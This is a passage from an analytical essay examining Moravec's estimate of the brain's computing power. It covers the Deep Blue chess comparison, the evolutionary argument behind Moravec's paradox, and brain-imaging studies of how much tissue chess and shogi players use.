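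Chess can therefore support a particular brain figure only if you have a good estimate of s × e that doesn't depend on a brain figure. To tell 10^14 from 10^13, the estimate would have to be accurate to within a factor of about three. It has to come from studying the brain, because looking at more games doesn't narrow B. If a Go program needs a hundred times the computing of a chess program to match an equally good player, then s × e for Go is a hundred times s × e for chess, but B cancels out and remains as uncertain as before. Brain imaging may help show which tissue works on the game. But how much computing that tissue does, and how much of it an efficient program could skip, is close to the question Moravec was trying to answer with the retina.

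### Turning chess chips into MIPS

So far we have taken Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS as given. Moravec rated recent ordinary computers using standard sets of test programs, which he said usually agreed within a factor of two. A chess chip can't run those programs, so its rating depends on an estimated number of instructions per position.

The chip has a central grid of 64 small circuits, one for each square of the board. To find a capture, the circuits under the moving side's pieces send signals along the lines on which those pieces attack. The circuits that receive a signal compare the values of their pieces, and the chip selects the most valuable one. A second step finds the least valuable piece that can capture it. All the circuits work at once, and the chip processes an average position in about ten clock cycles. An ordinary program must check the pieces and squares one after another.

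Hsu's 1999 article estimates that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions per position. At 40,000, Deep Blue would be equivalent to 8 million MIPS, or about a twelfth of Moravec's figure for the brain. The slides from Hsu's talk give a range of 25 to 100 billion instructions a second for each chip, or 10,000 to 40,000 per position. David Fotland, a programmer who attended the talk and asked questions afterwards, reported the lower figure, about 10,000, in *Deep Blue chip talk* (1998). That would make Deep Blue equivalent to 2 million MIPS, a fiftieth of the brain figure. Moravec's own figure of 16,000 instructions per position lies between 10,000 and 40,000.

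Some programs appear to have used far fewer instructions per position, based on another of Hsu's figures. In early 1997 a hardware bug and a slow clock cut a test chip to between 7 and 14 percent of its normal speed, or at least 140,000 positions a second. Hsu says this was about as fast as the fastest commercial chess program on a PC with a 180-megahertz Pentium Pro. That processor could complete at most three instructions per clock cycle, or 540 million a second, so the program can't have used more than about 4,000 instructions per position. At that rate Deep Blue would be equivalent to at most 800,000 MIPS, less than a hundredth of Moravec's brain figure.

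But the slowed-down chip won all ten games it played against two of the best commercial programs. It examined positions no faster than they did, so its advantage probably came from how it evaluated them. The chip could score pins, trapped pieces, the shelter around a king and many other features that would have taken a PC program a lot of time to score. Hsu warned against reading much into the size of the win, because the chip had repeatedly exploited serious weaknesses in the PC programs. Even so, positions per second is a poor unit for comparing chess machines, and an estimate of the computation needed per position in one kind of program can't safely be applied to another.

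It's also unclear which instructions to count. An ordinary computer could imitate the chip step by step, or it could get the same answer in its own way. To spot a repeated position, for example, the chip compares the board with each of the last 32 positions, which takes it almost no time. Programmers normally store past positions in a table and look them up, which takes a computer far fewer steps than imitating the chip would. Counting the instructions needed to imitate the chip therefore includes work that a sensible program would skip. Moravec said his chart rated each machine or animal by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. By that standard, Deep Blue's rating should be the speed of the slowest ordinary computer that could play as well with the best possible program, and 3 million MIPS is only an upper limit on that speed.

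The result also depends on which speed is used. At full capacity, Deep Blue's 480 chips could have examined about a billion positions a second, but the system used only about a fifth of that capacity. Moravec used the sustained rate, which seems right, since idle chips don't help to choose a move. IBM's *Deep Blue* gives a very different figure of 11.38 billion floating-point operations a second. That is about 57 operations per position, far too few to account for the chips' work, so the figure probably describes the ordinary processors that controlled them. Dividing it by 10^14 would imply that Kasparov used his brain with an efficiency of about 1/9,000.

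Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who commented on Moravec's essay, took the conversion too far in a different way. He guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's chess chips. Moravec had written that Deep Blue had 256 of them, so a desktop computer with less than $6,000 of extra parts might match it. Since the reprogrammable chips could also be used for other tasks, Clemmensen suggested that the hardware for human-level AI was already available. But the figure of 3 million MIPS counts the instructions per second that the circuits replace at chess. If they were rewired for speech or vision, they might replace far fewer, or perhaps more.

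These conversions put Deep Blue anywhere from under 1 million to 8 million MIPS. An uncertainty of about tenfold is tolerable when the brain figures differ by much more, but it is as large as the difference between 10^13 and 10^14, so it would make even a good estimate of s × e less precise.

### What the match could rule out

A chess match could rule out an estimate of the brain's computing power only if the estimate is too low. If playing at Kasparov's level requires some minimum amount of computing, then a brain that plays at that level must be capable of at least that much. If the minimum is close to Deep Blue's 3.2 × 10^12 operations a second, Moravec's old figure of 10^12 is too low. The 4 to 7 million MIPS that we get by scaling the retina with its measured size would be just high enough, although Hsu's rating of 8 million MIPS for Deep Blue would put even that range in doubt.

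All this depends on Deep Blue having been close to the minimum, and there is little reason to think it was. To find the minimum by experiment, you would slow the machine down, or improve its program, until it could only just match its opponent. But IBM's team was trying to win a match. Hsu writes that chess knowledge took priority over speed, and that he spent little time making the chip faster because it was already fast enough. Within a decade, according to Fandom's *Deep Blue*, a PC program was playing a later world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, while examining only 8 million positions a second.

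The match was also too short to show exactly how well Deep Blue's computing let it play. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three. Against Kasparov's rating of about 2815, that score corresponds to a performance rating of about 2875, a figure Hsu declined to take too seriously. If we treat the six games as a random sample, the range within one standard error of that estimate runs from about 50 points below Kasparov's rating to about 180 above it. The year before, an earlier version had been level with Kasparov after four games, then lost the last two once he had worked out its weaknesses. Hsu concluded that speed alone had apparently not been enough.

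Without an argument that Deep Blue used close to the least computing needed to play at its level, the match doesn't rule out any estimate of the brain's computing power. A very inefficient machine can use more computing than a whole brain and still play chess only as well as a person.

### Chess as a rough check

Moravec could fairly reply that he never claimed to have proved anything. He wrote that chess "bolsters" his yardstick and that the result "supports" it. He also hadn't adjusted the brain figure to fit the match. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), the draft he put online, derives the figure of 100 million MIPS from the retina without mentioning chess. When Hanson complained that the published essay didn't anticipate objections, Moravec agreed that it was "a popular chapter" and said that he was better at making up ideas than at fighting for them.

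The best argument for Moravec draws on the whole history of computer chess. Over that history, the number of move sequences that machines explored grew ten-million-fold. They caught up with the best human player near the end of that growth, when they were within a factor of thirty of the brain's estimated power, rather than near the start, when they had a millionth of it. If the amount of computing had nothing to do with human skill, as McCarthy's faith in the computers of 1976 almost implies, this timing would be a surprising coincidence.

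This is evidence mainly against the view that computing power hardly matters. It is much weaker evidence for 10^14 in particular. If the brain figure were 10^16, the machines would have caught up at one three-thousandth of it, which is still in the upper half of the climb on a logarithmic scale. Chess may also be an unusually favourable example. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had long avoided chess, image analysis and speech recognition because they thought computer speed was holding those fields back. They preferred problems they thought depended on how much a program knew. So it isn't surprising that progress in chess followed the hardware, and that progress may be weak evidence about the rest of what a brain does.

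A good check should also be able to fail. Suppose beating Kasparov had taken a machine with the equivalent of 10^17 instructions a second, a thousand times Moravec's figure for the whole brain. Moravec could have concluded that his figure was far too low. But he could also have reasonably kept it, on the grounds that searching billions of positions is a very wasteful way to play chess.

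## The evolutionary argument that chess needs little computing

Moravec had a reason to expect people to use their brains inefficiently for chess, though he left it out of the chess calculation. Natural selection has been improving the way animals see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain should do both with little waste. Abstract reasoning is new, so the brain should be bad at it. A machine should therefore be able to match a person at abstract reasoning with much less computing than the person's brain does.

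The argument explains an observation that researchers now call Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He had noticed the contrast by 1978, when he reported in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that chess programs regularly played at good amateur level. He thought the computers he worked with were still a hundred thousand to a million times too slow for the functions "for which humans are specially wired".

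In his 1991 essay on universal robots, Moravec traced the contrast to the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs for pure reasoning already worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

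He thought rational thinking was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and that the parts of the brain devoted to it were "not well organized". In his view, people hadn't noticed how bad they were at it because they had no competition before computers. *Ripples and Puddles* (Moravec, 2000) compares calculation and other step-by-step thought to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. People can produce them only by concentrating hard enough to calm the water, which they never fully manage to do.

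In his 1998 essay, Moravec presented the same idea as a landscape in which height stands for how good people are at a skill. He put arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computer power is a slowly rising flood. He thought it had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, had since reached the foothills, and would cover the peaks within another half century.

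### What has to be true of the brain

The evolutionary argument concerns e in the equation T = B × s × e, the fraction of the tissue's computing that a program has to match. It depends on the brain organising recent skills poorly. Their short evolutionary history is one reason to expect that, but learning also organises the brain. Moravec himself wrote in 1998 that the brain seems to consist largely of regular structures, which learning carves into shape like blocks of marble.

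*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), an article for the research group Epoch AI, shows that genes can't set the strength of each connection in the brain, which leaves much to learning. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which is less than a gigabyte. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and storing one byte for each would take 100,000 gigabytes. Evolution can shape the brain's general layout and the way it learns, but each child still has to learn to see, much as a chess player has to learn chess. The layout for seeing may still be far better than anything the brain can use for chess, but the contrast between seeing and chess is less stark than Moravec made it.

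The argument also requires that the brain's poor organisation for chess means a program can do the job with less computing, and that someone can find this program. A brain might do a hundred times more computing than chess requires, but so might the only programs anyone knows how to write. The evolutionary argument is about the best possible program, not one that people have managed to build, such as Deep Blue.

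Even if this argument is right, it only ranks skills. Chess should have a lower e than seeing, but the argument fits one thirtieth, one three-thousandth and one ten-millionth equally well.

### One millionth and one thirtieth

Moravec's figures vary about that much. In a 1991 essay he remarked that average computers roughly equalled people at chess, which implied that chess needed one ten-millionth of the brain's computing power. In the same essay he wrote that AI had imitated some aspects of rational thought, but that this was "only about one millionth of the problem". Seven years later he used one thirtieth for chess.

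| Fraction | Year | Performance matched | Computing used | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000,000 | 1991 | People in general, at chess and theorem proving | An average computer, about 10^6 operations a second | A brain at 10^13 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1991 | Some aspects of rational thought | Not stated | The whole problem of human intelligence |
| 1/30 | 1998 | Kasparov, at chess | Deep Blue, about 3.2 × 10^12 instructions a second | A brain at 10^14 |

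Moravec didn't explain how he got the figure of one millionth. It probably comes from his estimate, in the preceding paragraph, that average computers were a million times less capable than people at perception, movement and common sense. If computers had matched people at reasoning but needed a million times more power for everything else, reasoning took about a millionth of the total power. He was working in round powers of ten, so this is close enough to one ten-millionth.

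Rounding can't explain the difference from one thirtieth. The change in his brain figure can't either, because we can compare the machines directly without it. Deep Blue had about as much computing power as three million average 1991 computers. But it was playing Kasparov, and the average computer only had to match people in general.

Judging by his chart of computer chess, this difference in opponents could be enough. Ratings on the chart rise from 800 to about 2700 as the number of move sequences increases ten-million-fold, or about 270 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a machine with a three-millionth of Deep Blue's power would be about 1,750 points weaker than Kasparov. Its rating would be a little over 1000, roughly that of a casual player. This estimate is crude because the rise came from better programs as well as faster search, so a 1991 program on a slow machine probably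 played better than this. Still, both fractions could be about right for the players they describe.

This reconciliation makes the evolutionary argument less useful for setting a budget. Kasparov and a casual player share the same evolutionary history, so chess is equally recent for both. If matching Kasparov takes millions of times more computing than matching the casual player, we can't use evolutionary age to choose between the two budgets.

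Erdil suggests that large differences between people in a skill are a sign that evolution has optimised it poorly. Nobody is born with a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but one mathematician may easily be ten times as productive as another. By this test, humans are very poorly optimised for chess, as Moravec thought. But a large spread between players also makes it more important for anyone setting a compute budget to say which player the program has to match.

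### Knowledge and search

In a comment on the 1998 essay, the economist Robin Hanson objected that many AI researchers thought their problems depended more on knowledge than on speed. Moravec replied that those researchers had made "a giant mistake" by trying to skim off the conscious surface of human thought. He said that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as trillions of bytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would help anyone acquire all that knowledge. Moravec answered that if someone suddenly gave a few researchers enormous computers, other bottlenecks would appear, but that for the time being computing power limited progress.

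Hanson's objection matters for the evolutionary argument because a recent skill can be hard for a machine if it requires a lot of knowledge. Moravec's 1991 essay gives the example of a medical diagnosis program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it contains no information about what people, diseases or bicycles are. Medicine is no older than abstract reasoning, but unlike chess, whose rules fit on a page, it requires a great deal of knowledge about the world.

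The New Savanna blog post *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes Samuel Albanie, a computer vision researcher who came to accept Moravec's view in 2021, after a simple system with far more training compute did better than the vision systems he had spent months designing by hand. Bill Benzon, the blog's author, replies that enough computing is necessary but not sufficient. Albanie's experience weakens the distinction Hanson drew, because training can turn computing into knowledge. But it is evidence about training compute, and a program that took a great deal of computing to train may need little to run.

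Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, made a different objection in 1998, that a machine needs the right structure as well as speed. He thought this structure was relatively easy to find for chess, where searching a tree of moves works well, harder for Go, and harder still for everyday thought. If he was right, computers may have mastered chess early because it suits search, regardless of how long humans have had the skill.

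Moravec's reply didn't mention Go. He argued that scale matters more than most AI researchers thought, and pointed out that a mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, while computers had a hundred million times less power than a human brain. That is a fair reason to doubt that anyone could have written a human-level program for the computers of the time, but it doesn't explain why two games that are equally new to the brain should differ so much in difficulty for machines.

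### A new game on old machinery

Chess is a recent game, but people may play it with much older abilities. Moravec allowed for this in *Mind Children*, writing that reasoning works only because older and much more powerful sensorimotor knowledge supports it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published by AI as Normal Technology in January 2026. He suggests that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a person or machine could learn without this sensorimotor knowledge.

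A strong player who sees at a glance that a king is in danger seems to be doing something more like recognising a face than proving a theorem. Moravec's 1991 essay lists "intuitive and visual problem solving" among the abilities at which computers were a million times less capable than people. If Kasparov's chess relies on these abilities, the evolutionary argument is no reason to expect him to use his brain inefficiently.

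Moravec could reply in two ways. Tissue that evolved to recognise predators and fruit may be very inefficient at recognising weak pawns. And a program doesn't have to recognise anything the way a person does, as long as it picks equally good moves. With these replies, a small computing budget for chess is still possible, but Moravec would have to give up the claim that chess needs little computing because reasoning evolved recently, since players would be using older tissue for much of the task.

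### Go, mathematics and writing

Go is a better test of the rule than chess because Moravec didn't build the argument around it. Both games are recent in evolutionary terms and have complete rules and a clear winner, so evolutionary age predicts no difference between them. Yet DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion about twenty years after computers won at chess, as the robotics company Physical Intelligence notes in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). Duch was right that Go needed a different kind of program. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and concentrated its search on the promising lines.

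Some mathematics fits the rule well. In 1996 a program called EQP used very little computing to prove a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. According to Moravec, it ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, which comes to about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions. If Moravec's figure for the brain is right, a brain does that much computing in a second and a half.

But EQP worked on one narrow kind of problem. Physical Intelligence also notes that large language models can now solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They probably use far more computing than EQP did. Erdil estimated the brain's computing at 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s and thought that the leading AI systems of 2024 used more, both in training and in use. Algebra conjectures and olympiad questions in ordinary language are equally recent in evolutionary terms,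 so recency can't explain the difference in computing.

Written language gives a similarly mixed result. By the end of the 1980s, programs could read most printed text on 10-MIPS computers, which had a ten-millionth of the computing power Moravec later estimated for the brain. Erdil counts language as a new skill and isn't surprised that fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots. Moravec's rule predicts this order if language is new. But if Erdil is right about the systems behind those chatbots, the computing they used wasn't small compared with a brain's. Those systems also do many other things, so their size is only an upper limit on what writing needs, and a much smaller program might write equally well.

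Chatbots fit the 1998 landscape less well. Moravec put social interaction on the peaks, next to hand-eye coordination. Conversation is only part of social interaction, but machines became good at it while robots still had trouble picking things up.

### Housework

The contrast Moravec described still held for old skills in late 2025. Posa (2025), in *Physical Learning for Robotics*, wrote that robots couldn't match even a toddler's dexterity, especially in handling objects. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) reported that speakers at a December conference made the same point about humanoid robots. Many could do acrobatics but had trouble with stairs or picking up a glass of water.

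Robots were already getting better at household tasks. Benjie Holson, a roboticist, had proposed a set of household challenges that he thought would require robots to overcome their usual limits, such as having no sense of touch. One was to cook and plate a sunny-side-up egg. He told Scientific American that robots had met almost all of the challenges within about three months, and that he had wildly underestimated what they could do with vision and simple grippers. When he visited Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots had no force sensing at all. *The Robot Olympics Are Here* (Harvey, 2025) describes the company's own tests of a robot on doors, keys and a greasy pan. These challenges were hand-picked, and a robot that can cook an egg in a demonstration may not be able to do it in every kitchen.

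Three months is too short for faster computers to explain much of the progress. Holson may have misjudged what existing methods could do, or the companies may have trained their robots better. Either way, the tasks had looked hard for reasons other than a lack of operations per second.

Moravec's forecast for robots supports the same conclusion. In 1991 he budgeted a billion operations a second for a useful robot to find its way around, locate objects and plan its arm movements, and he expected it to climb stairs and handle most objects. Erdil compares his estimate of the brain's computing with the power of one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, which suggests that the chip has at least 100,000 times Moravec's budget. Robots in 2025 could have had far more computing than Moravec thought they needed, yet many still struggled with stairs. Either his budget was much too small, or robots mainly lacked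 something else, such as experience handling objects or better hands.

### Does age predict the computing a task needs?

Narayanan thinks nobody has properly tested Moravec's paradox. To do that, you would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot the results. He argues that researchers mostly talk about tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, because those are the interesting ones. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. If you leave out both groups, people and machines will look like opposites. An earlier post, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, makes a similar criticism but doesn't conclude that we should reject the idea.

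The criticism is sound if the paradox is meant to predict what machines will be able to do next. Narayanan points out that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until neural networks running on graphics chips made rapid progress around 2012. The criticism is weaker against a claim about compute budgets, because these budgets estimate the computing needed to match people. Predicting stock prices is hard for everyone, so a program can match most people at it with very little computing. Tasks that are hard for both people and machines are therefore not counterexamples to Moravec's claim that machines need little computing to match people at things people do badly.

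Tasks that are easy for both people and computers are more of a problem. Animals have judged brightness for as long as they have had eyes, and a program can do it by averaging some numbers. Natural selection may have made the brain extremely efficient at this task, but the task still needs very little computing. Erdil gives another example, basic communication, which is also old, although computers exchange information much faster than people do. He thinks natural selection put little pressure on communication for most of that time, so he would consider selection pressure as well as age. He also takes into account how much training data machines can get.

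Even that combination is at best a guide to e, and a budget also depends on s. Moravec estimated in 1978 that a slug or worm needs only a thousand neurons, while eyes that form images need a billion. At his later rate of 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, everything a slug does takes 1 MIPS and eyesight takes a million MIPS. The slug's way of life and eyesight are both very old, so natural selection has had time to make them efficient. Eyesight needs a million times more computing because it uses a million times more neurons.

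## How much of the brain a chess player uses

Counting neurons gives a usable share for eyesight because the eyes and the visual areas do mostly one job. No part of the brain works only on chess, so to find the tissue share, s in the equation T = B × s × e, we'd have to look at people's brains while they play. Neuroscientists have done this for about three decades, and the earliest study that Campitelli (2006) lists is from 1994. But they mostly wanted to find where in the brain chess happens, and to estimate s we need to know how much of the brain it uses.

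### Four meanings of "the tissue a player uses"

The phrase could refer to any of these:

1. tissue that is more active during chess than during some comparison task
2. tissue whose loss makes a person play worse
3. tissue that practice has changed
4. all the tissue at work while a person plays, including whatever handles sight, memory and attention

The visual areas at the back of the brain work throughout a game, so the fourth meaning includes them. The first largely excludes them if the comparison task uses equally complicated pictures. The second may exclude them too, since strong players can play blindfold, with someone reading out the moves. Practice needn't change them in any way a scanner can detect. Nobody can play without the brainstem, because it keeps people breathing, but it doesn't help to choose a move.

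The fourth meaning comes closest to what a compute budget needs, but it includes too much. A chess program receives the position as data, so it doesn't have to tell a bishop from a pawn by sight. Some of a player's brain is also busy with things other than the game, such as sitting upright or worrying about the clock.

### Scanning people while they play

Most of the studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). When part of the brain works harder, extra oxygen-rich blood flows into it over the next few seconds, and the scanner detects the change. Researchers divide the brain into small blocks called voxels and test each one for a difference in signal between two conditions, such as solving a chess problem and looking at an empty board. The coloured patches on a published brain map are the voxels that passed the test.

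*A functional MRI study of high-level cognition. I. The game of chess* (Atherton, Zhuang and colleagues, 2003) compared the analysis of chess positions with a spatial task whose pictures matched those in the chess task. Chess produced more activity in the occipital, parietal and upper frontal lobes on both sides of the brain, and somewhat more on the left. The occipital lobes contain the main visual areas, so chess seems to have increased activity in visual tissue even though the pictures matched.

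Skill made little difference to the main brain networks players used in a study of Chinese chess. *Large-Scale Brain Networks in Board Game Experts* (Duan, Liao and colleagues, 2012) compared brain scans of 15 masters and grandmasters with those of 15 novices who knew the rules and some simple strategies. Each person had 20 seconds for each of nine checkmate problems, and looked at empty boards and randomly scattered pieces in between. The masters solved 7.8 problems on average and the novices 2.3. Both groups activated the same frontal and parietal networks, which people use for attention, working memory and decisions, and the researchers found no difference in that activation. But the default mode network, a set of regions that is busier when people rest, became quieter over a wider area in the masters than in the novices.

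If s were the size of the active network, a master and a novice would have about the same s. With the same e, they would get about the same compute budget, although the master solved more than three times as many problems. So either e differs greatly between them or the size of the network is a poor measure of s.

Studies using other methods and tasks do find differences. In 2001 Ognjen Amidzic and colleagues recorded magnetic signals from the brains of 20 players during games against a computer. According to a summary by Duan and colleagues, grandmasters had more bursts of fast rhythmic activity in the frontal and parietal cortex than amateurs did. This is evidence that the two groups relied on different tissue, but a count of bursts doesn't measure how much computing either group did.

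*It Takes Two* (Bilalić, Kiesel and colleagues, 2011) tested 8 experts, with an average Elo rating of 2130, and 8 hobby players on a three-by-three board. The players said whether a black piece was a rook or a knight in one task, said whether it was giving check in another, and told a square from a diamond in a control task. Both groups used areas on the left of the brain that also respond to tools and other everyday objects, but only the experts made extra use of the matching areas on the right. The experts were also faster at spotting checks, so the better players seem to have used more brain tissue.

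Research on intelligence would have suggested the opposite. Grabner (2006), who recorded the brain waves of 47 tournament players, describes considerable evidence that brighter people show lower and more focused brain activation. We therefore can't even assume that s rises with skill.

### What the comparison task removes

Studies of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, show how much the first meaning of tissue share depends on the comparison. Xiaohong Wan and colleagues at the Japanese research institute RIKEN scanned 17 professionals and 17 strong amateurs. Wan, Cheng and Tanaka (2016) describe the procedure in *The Neural System of Postdecision Evaluation in Rostral Frontal Cortex during Problem-solving*. Players saw a checkmate problem for one second, then had two seconds to pick the best first move from four options. In the control task, the board held only the opponent's pieces, and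 players had to find the king.

RIKEN's *Researchers uncover neural origins of expert intuition* (2011) reports that professionals activated several brain areas when they picked a move quickly. After the researchers subtracted the activity in the control task, only the head of the caudate nucleus remained in professionals, and no area remained in amateurs. The head of the caudate nucleus lies deep in the brain and makes up well under 1 percent of the brain's volume.

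The subtraction left no brain areas for strong amateurs, though they do use some of their brain to choose a shogi move. Presumably the areas that helped them find a move were about as active when they were looking for the king, so the subtraction removed them.

The same experiment gives a larger share with a different comparison. Wan and colleagues also compared the seconds spent on the problem with the pause afterwards, when players watched for a particular piece to appear. This comparison added areas towards the back of the frontal lobes. Areas nearer the front became active only after the player had chosen, and were more active when he was unsure of the choice. It's debatable whether those areas belong in a budget for the move. Their activity came too late to affect the choice here, but in a real game a player can have the same kind of second thoughts before touching a piece.

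The share of the brain a player uses may also differ between fast and slow games. According to RIKEN, professionals showed caudate activity when they moved quickly, but when they had longer to search for a move, their brain activity was confined to the cortex.

Researchers sometimes choose a comparison because it removes brain activity they aren't studying. *Expertise paradigms for investigating the neural substrates of stable memories* describes an experiment in which chess experts briefly held either chess positions or abstract scenes in mind. Both conditions need working memory, so comparing them cancels it out and leaves the experts' long-term knowledge of chess. This works for finding stored chess patterns, but an estimate of s based on it would leave out tissue that players need.

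Subtraction also assumes that adding chess to a task leaves the rest of the task unchanged, which psychologists call "pure insertion". If chess makes a player look at the board differently, the difference map includes some brain activity from looking as well as from chess.

### Injured and trained brains

To measure tissue share in the second sense, we'd need to study players with brain damage. The closest evidence Bilalić and colleagues give is that patients with damage to the left temporal areas can lose the ability to recognise or handle objects. This shows that the areas matter for objects in general. To test their role in chess, the researchers suggest magnetic stimulation, which can briefly excite or inhibit a brain region.

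Even a complete set of such tests wouldn't measure the share of the brain's computing that chess uses. If you cut a computer's power cable, it stops playing chess, but the cable does no computing. Tissue can also do useful work without being indispensable, if other tissue can take over.

There is more evidence on practice, but it is hard to convert into a share of the brain. Williams, Palace and colleagues reviewed 18 imaging studies in *Neural correlates of chess expertise* (2025) and warned that samples in this field are often small. In one of those studies, Hänggi and colleagues (2014) compared 20 male experts, whose average rating was 2366, with 20 male novices. The experts had less grey matter and thinner cortex where the occipital and temporal lobes meet and in the precuneus, part of the parietal lobe. Among the experts, those with more years of experience had a smaller caudate nucleus.

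The thinner cortex of adult chess experts probably doesn't mean that practice lowers the compute budget for chess by shrinking the tissue. Thinner cortex might reflect more efficient wiring, or people with such brains may be more likely to take up chess and stay with it. *A Brain Imaging Study on the Association Between Chess Expertise and Visual* reports that school-age experts had thicker cortex than novices in many frontal and parietal areas, roughly the opposite of the pattern in adults.

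A training experiment avoids the problem that people who take up the game may already differ from those who don't. Wan and colleagues taught 19 people who had never played shogi a small version on a five-by-five board, and scanned them near the start and at the end of 15 weeks. The participants practiced for an average of 40 minutes a day, or about 70 hours in total. According to the abstract reposted in *Brain correlates of developing intuition* (Bownds, 2013), activity in the head of the caudate developed along with the ability to find good moves quickly, and people with more caudate activity performed better.

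This is a little hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which strong amateurs with far more experience of full shogi showed no such activity. Perhaps the small game is simple enough that people can see a good move at once after 70 hours of practice, while the full game takes a professional's experience. In any case, the third meaning covers what learning changed, which may be a small part of what the player uses. Someone who learns chess as an adult already has most of the sight, memory and attention the game requires.

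### From coloured patches to computing

Suppose we settled on the right comparison. We still couldn't measure the coloured area and call it s.

The size of the patches depends on how strict the statistical test is. When Bilalić and colleagues compared spotting a check with naming the piece, no area passed their normal test, although players took clearly longer over the checks. Part of the left parietal lobe appeared only after the researchers relaxed the threshold, and activity there differed between experts and novices. They acknowledge that their experiment may have been too small to detect the effect. With more players, smaller differences pass the test, so the patches tend to grow even though the players' brains are doing the same thing.

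The test also misses small patches. To count in Duan's study, a patch had to cover at least 22 voxels, each two millimetres on a side, or about 0.18 cubic centimetres. That is about one part in 8,500 of the brain, but it would contain around 7 million neurons at the density that the neuroscientist Peter Lennie gives for human cortex. If the brain's computing power is 100 million MIPS, spread evenly through its volume, a patch that size has nearly 12,000 MIPS. This is more than twenty times the top speed of the Pentium Pro on which one of the best commercial chess programs ran in early 1997. By Moravec's own figures, then, a patch too small to appear on the map could have enough computing power for a very good chess program.

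Scans also blur together brain activity from different times. Nakatani and Yamaguchi (2014), in *Quick concurrent responses to global and local cognitive information underlie intuitive understanding*, found that frontal and temporal areas of shogi experts' brains responded about 200 milliseconds after a position appeared, with a second response in temporal and parietal areas at about 700 milliseconds. The fMRI studies by Wan and Duan took one picture of the brain every two seconds, so tissue that worked briefly and tissue that worked throughout can look much the same.

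The largest problem is the brain's baseline energy use. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) notes that the brain's total energy use doesn't change with normal variations in mental activity. Most of the energy goes to upkeep. The cortex accounts for about 44 percent of the brain's energy use. Lennie estimates that only 13 percent of the cortex's share goes to restoring the balance of charged particles after nerve impulses. Another 38 percent keeps neurons and their supporting cells ready to signal, and nearly all the rest goes to processes unrelated to signalling.

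Based on these figures, doubling the firing rate of every neuron in the cortex would raise the brain's total energy use by about 13 percent of 44 percent, or roughly 6 percent. Doubling the rate in only a tenth of the cortex would raise the total by about 0.6 percent. The extra energy a player uses therefore doesn't measure the share of the brain at work. Local changes can be much larger. Lennie cites a rise of about 50 percent in the visual cortex's glucose use when people go from darkness or closed eyes to a rich flickering image. But the visual cortex was already working before the flicker started, and subtracting the earlier level from the later one leaves that work out.

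Finally, we have to convert tissue into computing. By Lennie's figures, the whole neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, takes up about 475 cubic centimetres, which is 32 percent of Moravec's figure for the whole brain's volume. It has 19 billion neurons, 19 percent of Moravec's 100 billion, and uses 44 percent of the brain's energy. Even if we knew that a player used all of the neocortex and nothing else, s could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.44, depending on which measure we use.

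### Tissue that does several jobs

Much of the brain tissue a player uses for chess also does other work, which we have ignored so far. The fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the brain, responds strongly when people look at faces. Bilalić (2013), in *Fusiform Face Area in Chess Expertise*, showed 12 experts and 14 novices faces, single chess pieces and full positions. The experts' face area responded more to full positions than the novices' did, but the groups did not differ in their response to single pieces. Faces produced the strongest response in both groups.

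Bilalić also describes earlier experiments in which experts' face area responded to chess positions even when the experts were only counting the pieces. An expert's brain apparently processes a position as a whole even when the task doesn't require it. This is a reason for caution about the fourth meaning of tissue share, because tissue can respond to chess without helping to choose the move.

Researchers disagree about whether the face area has much to do with chess. According to the Center for BrainHealth, Daniel Krawczyk and colleagues scanned 12 men, half of them experts, and found that their face-selective regions weren't selective for chess. According to the review by Williams and colleagues, *Revisiting the Role of the Fusiform Face Area in Expertise* (Bilalić, 2016) tested 28 experts and 32 novices, and again found that chess positions activated the face area more in experts than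 in novices. The larger study deserves more weight, but a face area that responds more to chess in experts could still prefer faces.

Chess, like many other skills, uses brain areas that also serve other purposes. The Psychologist describes radiologists who use the fusiform gyri on both sides of the brain to take in a chest X-ray at a glance, while medical students use only one side. According to *The neural circuitry of expertise*, board-game experts also use regions that people use to work out what others are thinking. Go uses many of the same parts of the cortex as chess. *A functional MRI study of high-level cognition. II. The game of GO (2003)* lists prefrontal, parietal, occipital and temporal areas among those that became more active. Yet Go was much harder for computers to master, so knowing which brain areas people use for a game evidently doesn't tell you how hard it is for a computer.

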